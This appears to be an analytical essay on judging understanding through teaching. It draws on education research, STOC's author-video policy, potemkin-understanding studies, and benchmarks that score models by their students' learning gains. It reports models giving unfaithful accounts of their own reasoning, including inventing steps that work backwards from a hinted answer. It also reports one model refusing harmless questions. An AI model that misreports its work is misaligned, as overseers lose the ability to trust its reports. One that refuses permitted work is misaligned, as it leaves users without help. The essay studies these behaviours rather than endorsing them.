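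The procedure works because most people have no stored explanation of how a zip works, so they have to build one and discover the missing steps. "Invert and multiply" is likely to produce the same illusion, since someone who uses the rule every week may think they understand it until a child asks why it works. The exercise would not expose gaps in a language model's understanding if the model had a stored explanation.

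In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Michelene Chi and her colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied solved physics problems. Students who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves, often by connecting a step to a principle, and had noticed more often when they didn't understand. Weaker students tended to think they had followed everything. Asking students what is still unclear to them could therefore help an examiner judge how well they understand the material.

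In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues had 14 eighth-graders explain each line of a text about the circulation of the blood, while 10 others read it twice. Explaining improved understanding, as the students who explained learned more. Explaining a great deal was also a sign of understanding, since all the students who did so ended with a correct model of the circulation, whereas many of the others didn't.

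*Understanding Tutor Learning* (Roscoe and Chi, 2007) reviews research on students who tutor other students. It distinguishes knowledge-telling, in which the tutor repeats the textbook with little added, from knowledge-building, in which the tutor makes new connections, checks whether the explanation makes sense and repairs it when it doesn't. Roscoe and Chi found that tutors tend towards knowledge-telling, even after training, and that they do more knowledge-building when the pupil asks a searching question.

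So a tutor who recites a rule may understand it well but not have needed to use that understanding. When the problem is 1¾ ÷ ½, "flip it and multiply" is enough for a pupil who wants to finish his homework. If he asks why the answer is bigger than the number he started with, the tutor has to talk about how many halves fit into 1¾. What an examiner can learn about the tutor depends partly on how good the pupil's questions are.

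Universities and professional bodies have long used oral examinations for this purpose. Their main weakness is reliability, or how far a candidate would get the same mark from another examiner on other topics. *Achieving acceptable reliability in oral examinations* (Wass, Wakeford and colleagues, 2003) analysed an examination for British family doctors in which each candidate took two 20-minute orals, each with a pair of examiners. Differences between candidates accounted for less than half of the variation in marks, and the rest came from the topics, the examiners and general error. The reliability was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.8 the organisers wanted.

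By a standard formula, doubling the length of a test raises its reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r). A reliability of 0.65 would rise to about 0.79, so four orals would have come close to the target. One lesson on one sum has the same weakness as one oral, because a candidate may happen to get a topic or pupil that suits them.

Reliability also doesn't show that an oral exam measures understanding. Examiners might agree perfectly because they all reward confidence, as Dr Fox's audiences apparently did. An oral exam measures understanding better when the examiners know the subject and mark specific things, such as whether a candidate who inverted the wrong fraction can say what the resulting 2/7 means.

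### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to have a video in which an author explains it. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools have made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee expects that such authors couldn't explain their result well or say what to work on next.

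The committee also feared a large increase in submissions. The two previous meetings had each received about 800, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video on the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs, and describe it as evidence of the authors' understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and organize the talk, but one of them has to give it and be visible on screen. Polish doesn't count. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The expert blind spot makes this rule severe, because some people who understand their proofs explain them badly.

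Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC began asking authors for videos in 2020 because of COVID. Reviewers may now treat the talk in a video as evidence about the speaker.

The video is a better test than the Doctor Fox lecture in one way, because the reviewers are experts and double talk shouldn't get past them. It is worse in another, because the committee worries about speakers who "cannot answer basic questions about their paper", and nobody can ask questions of a recording. An author could have an AI system write a clear talk, then rehearse it and deliver it well, much like Aristotle's actor. A ten-minute call with a reviewer would be harder to prepare for, but calls for all 1,665 papers would take about 280 hours.

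STOC's *Call for Papers* describes the new rules as experiments and sets 1 February 2027 as the deadline for notifying authors of decisions. Even then, it will be hard to tell how well the videos show whether authors understand their papers. Reviewers will know which talks they found poor, but they would need an independent check, such as questions at the conference, to know which authors had understood their work.

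### Teaching as a way to learn

Many students know the Feynman technique, in which you explain a topic in simple words as if to a child, notice where you get stuck, go back to the book and try again. The technique assumes that the teacher doesn't yet fully understand the topic and that teaching it will improve their understanding. A teaching test instead assumes that good teaching is a sign of understanding the teacher already has.

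In *The learning benefits of teaching*, Koh, Lee and Lim (2018) had some students study a text and then teach it without notes, while others taught it from notes. A week later, those who had taught without notes did better on a comprehension test. Their results were about the same as those of students who had only practised recalling the text, while students who had taught from notes did no better than those who had spent the time on arithmetic. The benefit of teaching probably came from recalling the material, and a person can teach a whole lesson from notes without getting that benefit.

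The two effects can be hard to separate in a single lesson. Suppose a trainee who knows only the rule "invert and multiply" starts to explain 1¾ ÷ ½. She draws a ribbon because the pupil looks lost, and sees for the first time that each metre gives two half-metre pieces. By the end she understands the division, and an examiner who reads the transcript may conclude that she understood it all along. To check whether she did, the examiner would have to question her before the lesson as well as after it.

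A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so it doesn't learn from teaching in the lasting way that the trainee does. It can still work something out during a conversation and use it a few lines later, because everything written so far is part of its input. If a model handles a pupil's third question well, the first two questions may have helped. An examiner can check by asking the third question at the start of a new conversation.

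## When a model's explanation and its performance come apart

People who can explain why 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½ can nearly always do the calculation, but researchers have found language models that explain an idea correctly and then fail to use it. They have also found a model that gave the right answer and then described a method it hadn't used. A lesson is mostly explanation, so an examiner who reads one needs to know how much a model's explanations can differ from its performance.

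### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can show that a student understands something because people misunderstand things in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

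To put this exactly, let X be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to the texts someone accepts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ the set that language models can have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts for which

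if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets everything in the keystone set right must therefore have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers.

Suppose people decide which stories fit 1¾ ÷ ½ in only three ways. Some decide correctly. Some think that dividing by a half means halving. Others accept only stories about splitting something into pieces of a given size. The last column shows an imaginary language model.

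| Story | Correct | Halving | Pieces only | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many half-cups are there in 1¾ cups of flour? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How much does each of two bowls get if they share 1¾ cups? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How fast does someone walk who covers 1¾ kilometres in half an hour? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The walking story is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation accept it. The model accepts it too, perhaps because speed problems are common in textbooks, but it also accepts the story about the bowls. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets a whole keystone set right without having the correct interpretation. Each text it then gets wrong is a potemkin.

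A keystone test made for people is also valid for language models if Fₗ = Fₕ, meaning that models can interpret the concept in exactly the ways people can. It would also be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people don't have. In the example, three stories allow 2³ = 8 interpretations, and people have three of them. If a model could have any of the eight, an examiner would need to ask about all three stories, and with a million stories, about all million. So any short test of understanding relies on an assumption about how the test-taker can go wrong. Sühr and colleagues made a similar point about test scores when they asked for measurement invariance.

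### Seven models and 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

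They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. In the classification task, a model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. In the generation task, it had to produce an example that met certain conditions, such as a game with a given number of players. In the editing task, it had to change or complete an example, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly but failed to produce a rhyme when it had to write in the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

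The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate to make guessing equal 1. The models actually misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks, though some critics have mistakenly halved all three figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, with a failure rate of 0.23, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 0.62.

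The 94.2% also limits how much we can learn from a correct definition. Suppose the models understood the concept in half of the 224 cases and defined it correctly in all of those. To reach 94.2% overall, they must also have defined it correctly in 88.4% of the other half. The likelihood ratio of a correct definition would then be 1/0.884, or 1.13, so a correct definition would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to only 53%. The worked example in the argument from teaching assumed a ratio of 1.19 for a polished explanation, which looks about right for these models.

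Critics object that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues list errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but this doesn't show how often people who can define strict dominance also fail to construct a game that has it. Students, too, can memorise definitions without understanding them. Getting 3½ isn't enough to show understanding even in people, as Ma's American teachers showed, though being able to define a haiku may come close.

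Some of the marking is also open to doubt. For the psychological biases, the models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers, but deciding whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias is partly subjective. The marking of poems and games is less disputable, and the models failed on those as well.

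To address the worry that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether it got ten further examples right. The longer test made only a modest difference. Ten out of ten is a hard standard, though, since a model that is right 95% of the time on each example would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

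### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could fail these tasks because it consistently applies a slightly wrong idea of a concept, like the person with the 5-8-5 haikus, or because it has no consistent idea of the concept. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write something that was, or was not, an example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, the average was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, and o3-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.03.

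This inconsistency is also a difficulty for the framework, which defines an interpretation as assigning one fixed value to each text. A model that accepts a slant rhyme in one conversation and rejects it in the next doesn't have an interpretation in that sense, even an incorrect one.

The researchers also built an automatic procedure that works for any subject. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. If the model got it right, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and then mark its own answers in a fresh conversation. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and mark those, to check that it didn't simply approve everything. In one example, a model that knew what second cousins are wrote a question in which one person tells another, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers". It correctly answered that the two would be third cousins,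 but then marked that answer wrong.

The disagreement rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, or 31% of the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking is wrong, and they count both as misunderstanding. The procedure misses wrong answers that the model approves, so the figure is a lower bound on mistakes. But a mistake need not come from misunderstanding, since even teachers who know their subject well occasionally mark a right answer wrong.

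The two automatic measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most about their own examples, yet they were among the three models with the lowest rates in the MMLU procedure. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its examples but had a higher MMLU rate of 0.66. If both procedures measured how well a model grasps concepts, one would expect similar rankings.

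### Knowing a procedure without following it

The same gap appears in simple arithmetic. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked models whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger, and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. Asked how to compare decimals, it said to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. In its worked example, it compared the same two numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger.

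Zhang attributes the gap between explanation and performance to the way models learn. A page that explains how to compare decimals and a page that compares two of them are both just text to predict, and nothing in the training makes the model apply the explanation when it does the comparison. Zhang also argues that the network can only approximate exact operations by fitting patterns, and expects the problem to persist however large models become. The evidence comes from older models working without external tools or aids to step-by-step reasoning.

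Zhang's example also suggests how a lesson could hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 got the comparison right when it wrote out the procedure, as a teacher normally does. The model can then follow its own explanation to the correct answer, so an examiner should also ask for 1¾ ÷ ½ alone, in a new conversation.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a newer case. Models had to write a text in which the word counts of the parts formed a palindrome, so that the first part was as long as the last, the second as long as the second-to-last, and so on. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, which showed that it had grasped the structure, but its counts were off by one word in two of the three pairs. A Llama model repeated the same text, so its counts matched automatically. The rules allowed this, and the Llama model got a higher mark than Claude,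 although Claude had shown more understanding of the task.

A teacher also has to apply what it can state about a pupil. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure for this in stories about people:

gap = accuracy in identifying what someone believes − accuracy in using that belief, for instance to predict what they will do.

A model might correctly identify that a pupil takes "divide by a half" to mean "divide in half", and still fail to predict that he will give 5/8 for 1¼ ÷ ½. The paper recommends reporting both accuracies and the gap between them, because a model that is bad at both tasks can have a gap of zero.

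### How consistent current models are

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of their benchmark on the models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, nearly all released since July 2026, on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

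Scored on a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one wrong answer in six, this is 5/15, or a third. The score for a family is the product of the figures for its four questions, so one slip in 24 answers cuts it from 1 to a third. On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

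These figures exaggerate how unreliable the models are with easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with explaining fractions. On the families about mathematics and following procedures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 98% on the strict measure.

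People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people each answered the first question in every family, and they were right 90.8% of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped any question that more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody gave them the same questions repeatedly, but if they had made mistakes at random at that rate, they would have got sixteen answers in a row right only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). Real mistakes are unlikely to be so random, but the figure is a reason not to treat every inconsistency as a lack of understanding.

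Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 93.8% on individual questions over four tries. If it failed questions because it lacked the skill that a family tests, it would fail all four questions in that family together, and its family score would also be about 93.8%. If its failures were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual family score was 80.5%, so failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family.

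A person who thinks that dividing by a half means halving will get 1¾ ÷ ½, 2¼ ÷ ½ and 5 ÷ ½ all wrong. Keystone tests depend on this kind of regularity, which current models mostly don't show. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, because about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while all 18 made only 11 mistakes in total on the other three, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four versions used the same logic.

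In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the problem and ignored a changed detail, as with the riddle about the surgeon. In another 132 cases, models made mistakes while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models could do before answering. On the mathematical and procedural families, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% with a lot of reasoning and 55.1% with a little. This partly supports Zhang, because it shows that a recent model depends heavily on working things out in writing. Zhang claims that such aids leave the underlying limit in place, but this matters less to an examiner if a model that uses them gets almost everything right.

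### Adding 36 and 59

In the cases so far, the model explained better than it performed, but the reverse also happens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

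When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct and is the one schools teach, but the tracing showed no sign that the model had used it. The model's explanation wasn't faithful, meaning that it didn't describe the process that produced the answer.

Anthropic suggests that this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. A model trained on lessons about fractions could likewise learn separately to write about ribbons and to produce the answer 3½.

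The part of the model that handled "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to academic journals. One reference required the year that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" part with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could use in very different settings, rather than just matching answers, even though it described its method wrongly when asked.

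Models can explain their work faithfully, but they don't always. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and researchers who traced its computation found that it did compute the square root of 64, as it claimed. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to that answer.

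Working backwards is the most troubling of these for a teaching test. A teacher model often has the answer before it writes the lesson, and may choose steps because they lead to 3½. If the answer key misprinted the answer as 3¼, the model might write an equally smooth lesson leading to 3¼. A school method that the model didn't use itself is at least a valid way to reach the right answer.

Anthropic warns that tracing captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even for short inputs, and that some of what it reveals may be an effect of the tools. In 2025, people needed a few hours to make sense of the trace for an input of a few dozen words, and a lesson is much longer.

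*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a related case from earlier research, in which models often handled new examples correctly but failed to state the general rule behind them. It adds that the researchers hadn't checked whether the examples fit only one rule. If they fit several, the examples themselves could lead a model to the wrong rule. For instance, a model that sees only 2 ÷ ½ = 4 might reasonably conclude that dividing by a half means squaring the number, because doubling and squaring give the same result for 2.

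### Right actions and wrong reasons

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own thinking, but a model can also be wrong about why something works in the world. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested this on two engineering tasks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model read some measurements, stated what it thought the problem was, chose a change and saw the result. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the outcome, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it referred to changed as the model had predicted.

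One task was to make programs run faster by adjusting the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. The other was to tune a small image-recognition network's hyperparameters, settings such as how fast it learns.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the compiler | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Tuning the network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

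In one compiler test, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In one round of tuning, the model correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made the network unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error measure from 0.77 to 1.17.

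Chacón Sartori attributes the difference between the tasks to how much the model can observe in each. Processor measurements are only indirect evidence of what is happening, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training data. These rules often work, but for reasons the model gets wrong. In a training run, the model can see problems directly, but seeing a problem isn't enough to identify which of 24 possible changes will fix it.

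This rests on only two tasks, which also differ in other ways. For example, the compiler task offered only 12 possible changes, and programmers have had decades to write down what tends to work. The +31 is also less reliable than it looks. When another experiment varied how many past rounds the model could see, its compiler changes succeeded at most 33% of the time on average. If its explanations had still been correct 41% of the time, the gap would have been no higher than −8. The −30 is easier to believe, since doctors can often diagnose diseases they can't cure, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence that a model's understanding is unlike ours.

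The most useful part of the paper for judging lessons is a condition from the theory of knowledge called basing, which requires an answer to depend on the reason for it. A student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and happens to write the correct answer doesn't know it. Chacón Sartori therefore credits a system with understanding only if its reasoning is consistent and matches how things really work, and its actions follow from that reasoning.

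An examiner could test whether a model's answer is based on its explanation by having it explain 1¾ ÷ ½ before answering, and editing the explanation partway through to say that every whole contains three halves. A model that then answers 5¼ is using the explanation. If it still answers 3½, it may be ignoring the explanation, or it may have noticed the mistake, as a good teacher would. The examiner would have to check whether it points out the error.

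### Whether a teacher has to use the method taught

Teachers often teach one method and use another. A teacher may estimate that 1,974 ÷ 47 is about 40, because 2,000 ÷ 50 is 40, and then show a class how to get 42 by long division. Many people would add 36 and 59 in their heads by adding 60 and taking away 1, but teach a child to carry, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they don't understand addition.

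A model's explanation is dishonest only if it presents the taught method as a report of what the model did. "How did you get that?" can be a request for such a report or for a reason to believe the answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask why someone said something usually want a justification, and that people have no more access to the workings of their brains than a language model has to its own workings. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was a good answer to the more common request, the one for a justification.

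That is a fair defence of the lesson, but it doesn't restore the lesson's value as evidence. A teacher who estimates in her head can also do long division on paper and use it to check her estimate, so her lesson describes something she can do. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested sometimes described things they couldn't do. So whether a model used the taught method on this occasion matters less than whether it can use that method when asked, including on problems where its usual shortcut would fail.

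The weight we should give a correct but unfaithful lesson also depends on what understanding is. Suppose a model explains 1¾ ÷ ½ by saying that every whole contains two halves, but got 3½ in some other way. Hills's ability-based account can credit the lesson in full, since the abilities she lists include giving the right explanation, regardless of how someone first reached the answer. But they also include drawing the conclusion from the reason, which a model with potemkin understanding might fail to do.

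Someone with a model-based account of understanding will want to know what produced the lesson. The model may represent how division works but not use that representation for quick sums, or it may represent only how teachers write. Tracing the answer can't settle which is true. In the addition case, the researchers traced what produced the 95, which doesn't show what produced the sentence about carrying. To judge a lesson on fractions, they would have to trace what produced the words of the lesson.

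Unfaithfulness hardly matters to Hannon, because a pupil who wanted a correct explanation got one. It matters much more to Queloz and Beckmann, who treat explaining as a sign of robust competence. If explaining and doing have separate sources in a language model, an examiner can infer little from a good explanation about how the model will perform. Hard cases and "what if" questions remain useful because they test performance directly.

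Chacón Sartori's condition is the strictest. Taken literally, it implies that the teacher who estimates lacks understanding, because her answer of about 40 didn't come from long division. She does meet a weaker condition, which is that she can get the answer by the method she teaches and can see why it agrees with her own. Suppose a model solves 1¾ ÷ ½ by doubling 1¾ to get 3½, but teaches the pupil to invert and multiply. An examiner can ask the model why the two methods always agree when the divisor is a half.

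## Scoring a model by what its student learns

An examiner who distrusts a model's explanations can measure what a student learns from them. The examiner tests the student, has the teacher model give a lesson, and tests the student again. The teacher's score is the learning gain, the second test score minus the first. In most such tests the student is also a language model, usually a weaker one, and it can start every teacher's lesson in exactly the same state. This removes a problem that Hill, Rowan and Ball had with first-graders, whose own differences accounted for most of the variation in their progress.

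### Four weak students and three rounds of guidance

*Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 teacher models by how much they improved four small student models. The researchers sampled 15,000 questions from 60 existing datasets and made them all multiple-choice, using weak models' mistakes as the wrong options. For the running example, the options might be 3½, 3¼, 7/8 and 2¾. The student picks one and gives brief reasons. The teacher reads the question and the student's answer, states whether the answer is correct, and writes some guidance. The student then reads the guidance and answers the question again. After three rounds, the researchers compare the student's last answers with its first.

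If P₀(j) is the percentage of questions that student j gets right alone, and P₃(j) the percentage after three rounds, the teacher's score is

gain = ¼ × Σ [P₃(j) − P₀(j)],

where the sum runs over the four students. A gain of 10 means that the students got 10 more questions right out of every 100, on average. The table gives results for seven of the teachers, all of them models from 2024 and early 2025. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of weights.

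| Teacher | Questions it answered correctly itself (%) | Student answers it judged correctly (%) | Students' gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.91 | 74.49 | 10.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.20 | 73.78 | 9.84 |
| GPT-4o | 76.97 | 75.70 | 8.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.23 | 74.09 | 6.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.93 | 53.82 | 5.61 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.38 | 67.63 | 1.89 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 57.12 | 54.08 | 0.91 |

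Students' gains measure something about a model that testing it directly doesn't. Qwen2.5-32B answered more questions correctly than any of the other 25 models, but its students gained only about two-thirds as much as those of the 72B model from the same family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason step by step, answered far fewer questions correctly than Gemma-2-27B, but its students gained about three times as much.

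It's hard to tell what ability the scores measure. After one round, students of the 72B Qwen model had corrected 20.9% of their wrong answers, and students of the 32B model 14.3%. The two models were about equally good at judging the students' answers, so the difference probably comes from their guidance. But the instructions let teachers guide the student "in any way you want", which includes working out the answer and announcing it. A model that did this more often would score higher without explaining anything better. Zhou and colleagues say that the teacher never sees the answer options, which would at least make it treat each question as an open one, but the sample teacher instructions they print include all four options.

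A teacher can raise a student's score just by saying whether each answer is correct. Suppose a student gets 40 out of 100 four-option questions right, and the teacher judges answers correctly 75% of the time. The teacher will then reject 45 of the 60 wrong answers and 10 of the 40 right ones. If the student replaces each rejected answer with one of the other three options at random, it will on average correct 15 answers and spoil 10. That is a gain of 5 points, half of the best gain in the table. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a teacher that gave only verdicts, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the guidance.

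Their own example of a successful lesson shows that a student's score can rise with little learning. The student had to add up four characters' cookies. It left one character out and got 202, remarked that the right answer was 298, and chose the option 318. The teacher pointed out the missing character. The student added up all four, got 298, and chose 318 again. The teacher then told it that 298 was correct and that it should check the options, and it chose 298. The hint about the missing character helped with the mathematics, but the score changed only when the teacher helped the student read the options.

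### What agreement with a leaderboard shows

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for their method is that it ranks models similarly to two well-known leaderboards, Chatbot Arena and LiveBench. On Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LiveBench is a benchmark whose makers try to keep its questions out of training data. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order.

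| Ranking method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena (mathematics) | Correlation with LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | 0.775 | 0.709 |
| Students' gain | 0.911 | 0.923 |

This is good evidence that the gain reflects something stable about the teachers. The correlation with Chatbot Arena also didn't depend much on the choice of students, staying between 0.907 and 0.911 when any one of the four was left out.

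Neither leaderboard measures understanding, though. Arena's voters reward answers they like, and LiveBench counts right answers, so agreement with them can't show that a teaching test measures understanding. The agreement with LiveBench does suggest that a model's gain predicts its success on fresh questions better than its direct score on old questions does. That supports the claim that a model which teaches well will do well on related problems, but not the stronger claim that the model grasps why its answers are right.

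I would learn more from the models on which the two methods disagree.

The rankings by direct score and by student gain disagree most clearly on Qwen2.5-32B, which has the best direct score but a middling gain. An examiner could give it and the 72B model new, modified problems, such as one that asks what the leftover ribbon is a fraction of, and see which ranking their results match.

Zhou and colleagues also contaminated six models on purpose. They had GPT-4o answer questions from the test, kept 3,000 of its correct answers, and trained the models on them. Most of the six then answered more questions correctly but taught worse, which seems to be what one would hope to see when a model has stored the answers. But two of the stronger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4, hardly changed, so an examiner could not have spotted their contamination.

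The other models' scores may also have dropped because training on thousands of answers, whatever their subject, makes a model worse at giving guidance. Training the same models on 3,000 questions from outside the test would have shown whether this had happened. The experiment also covered only stored answers. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on tutoring conversations about the test questions, which would be a closer match for a model that has read thousands of lessons on fractions.

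### Hiding the test question from the teacher

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) made it much harder for the teacher to give the answer away. A model listed the syllabus topics that each question from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, draws on. The teacher sees the topics but not the question. It teaches them one by one, checks the student's replies, and stops when it judges that the student has mastered them all, or after 30 turns. The student, a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, then answers the question with access to the whole lesson. In the running example, the teacher would see "division of fractions" but not 1¾ ÷ ½. That calculation would then be a transfer problem, because the student would have to apply the lesson to it without help.

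The student attempted each of 166 mathematics questions 64 times. The table shows how often it was right on a single try and how often it was right at least once in 4 or 64 tries.

| What the student had | One try (%) | Four tries (%) | 64 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60.53 | 87.35 | 97.59 |
| The names of the topics | 64.90 | 84.74 | 96.99 |
| A lesson from a copy of itself | 66.54 | 85.54 | 98.19 |
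| A lesson from Qwen3-235B, the best teacher | 68.16 | 87.35 | 97.59 |

Li and colleagues report that the student scored 60.53% when given only the question. The best teacher raised that score by 7.63 points, and merely naming the topics raised it by 4.37, more than half as much. The best lesson therefore added 3.26 points more than a list of topics did, or between five and six questions out of 166.

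The student also gained 6.01 points when taught by a copy of itself, which was presumably no better at mathematics. The best teacher, a model over thirty times larger, raised that gain by only 1.62 points. GPT-5 raised it by 1.09 points, or about two questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not raise it at all when it reasoned before replying. Teachers that differ so much in mathematical ability produced similar gains, so the gains are weak evidence of how well any of them understands the mathematics.

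Comparing one try with many helps to separate teaching something new from drawing out what the student already knew. If a student has probability p of getting a question right on one try, the probability of at least one right answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a lesson raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 on a question, the student's four-try score on that question rises only from 94% to almost 100%. The score rises much more, from 0 to 76%, if the lesson raises p from 0 to 0.3 on a question the student could never answer before. Lessons that taught new things should therefore raise the scores for several tries. The best teacher's lessons left these scores unchanged, at 87.35% for four tries and 97.59% for 64. Li and colleagues conclude that teaching mainly helped the student use abilities it already had.

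The four-try figures support this better than the 64-try figures do. A student guessing at random on multiple-choice questions with four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 tries. The untaught student's 97.59% is therefore little evidence of what it knew, and a lesson could raise that score by almost nothing. With four tries, random guessing would score only 68%.

Drawing out what pupils already know is a large part of good teaching. A person who hears "think how many halves there are in a whole" may work out 3½ from what they already know. But if a short list of topics can draw out much of the same knowledge, the student's improvement is weak evidence that the teacher had any knowledge to pass on.

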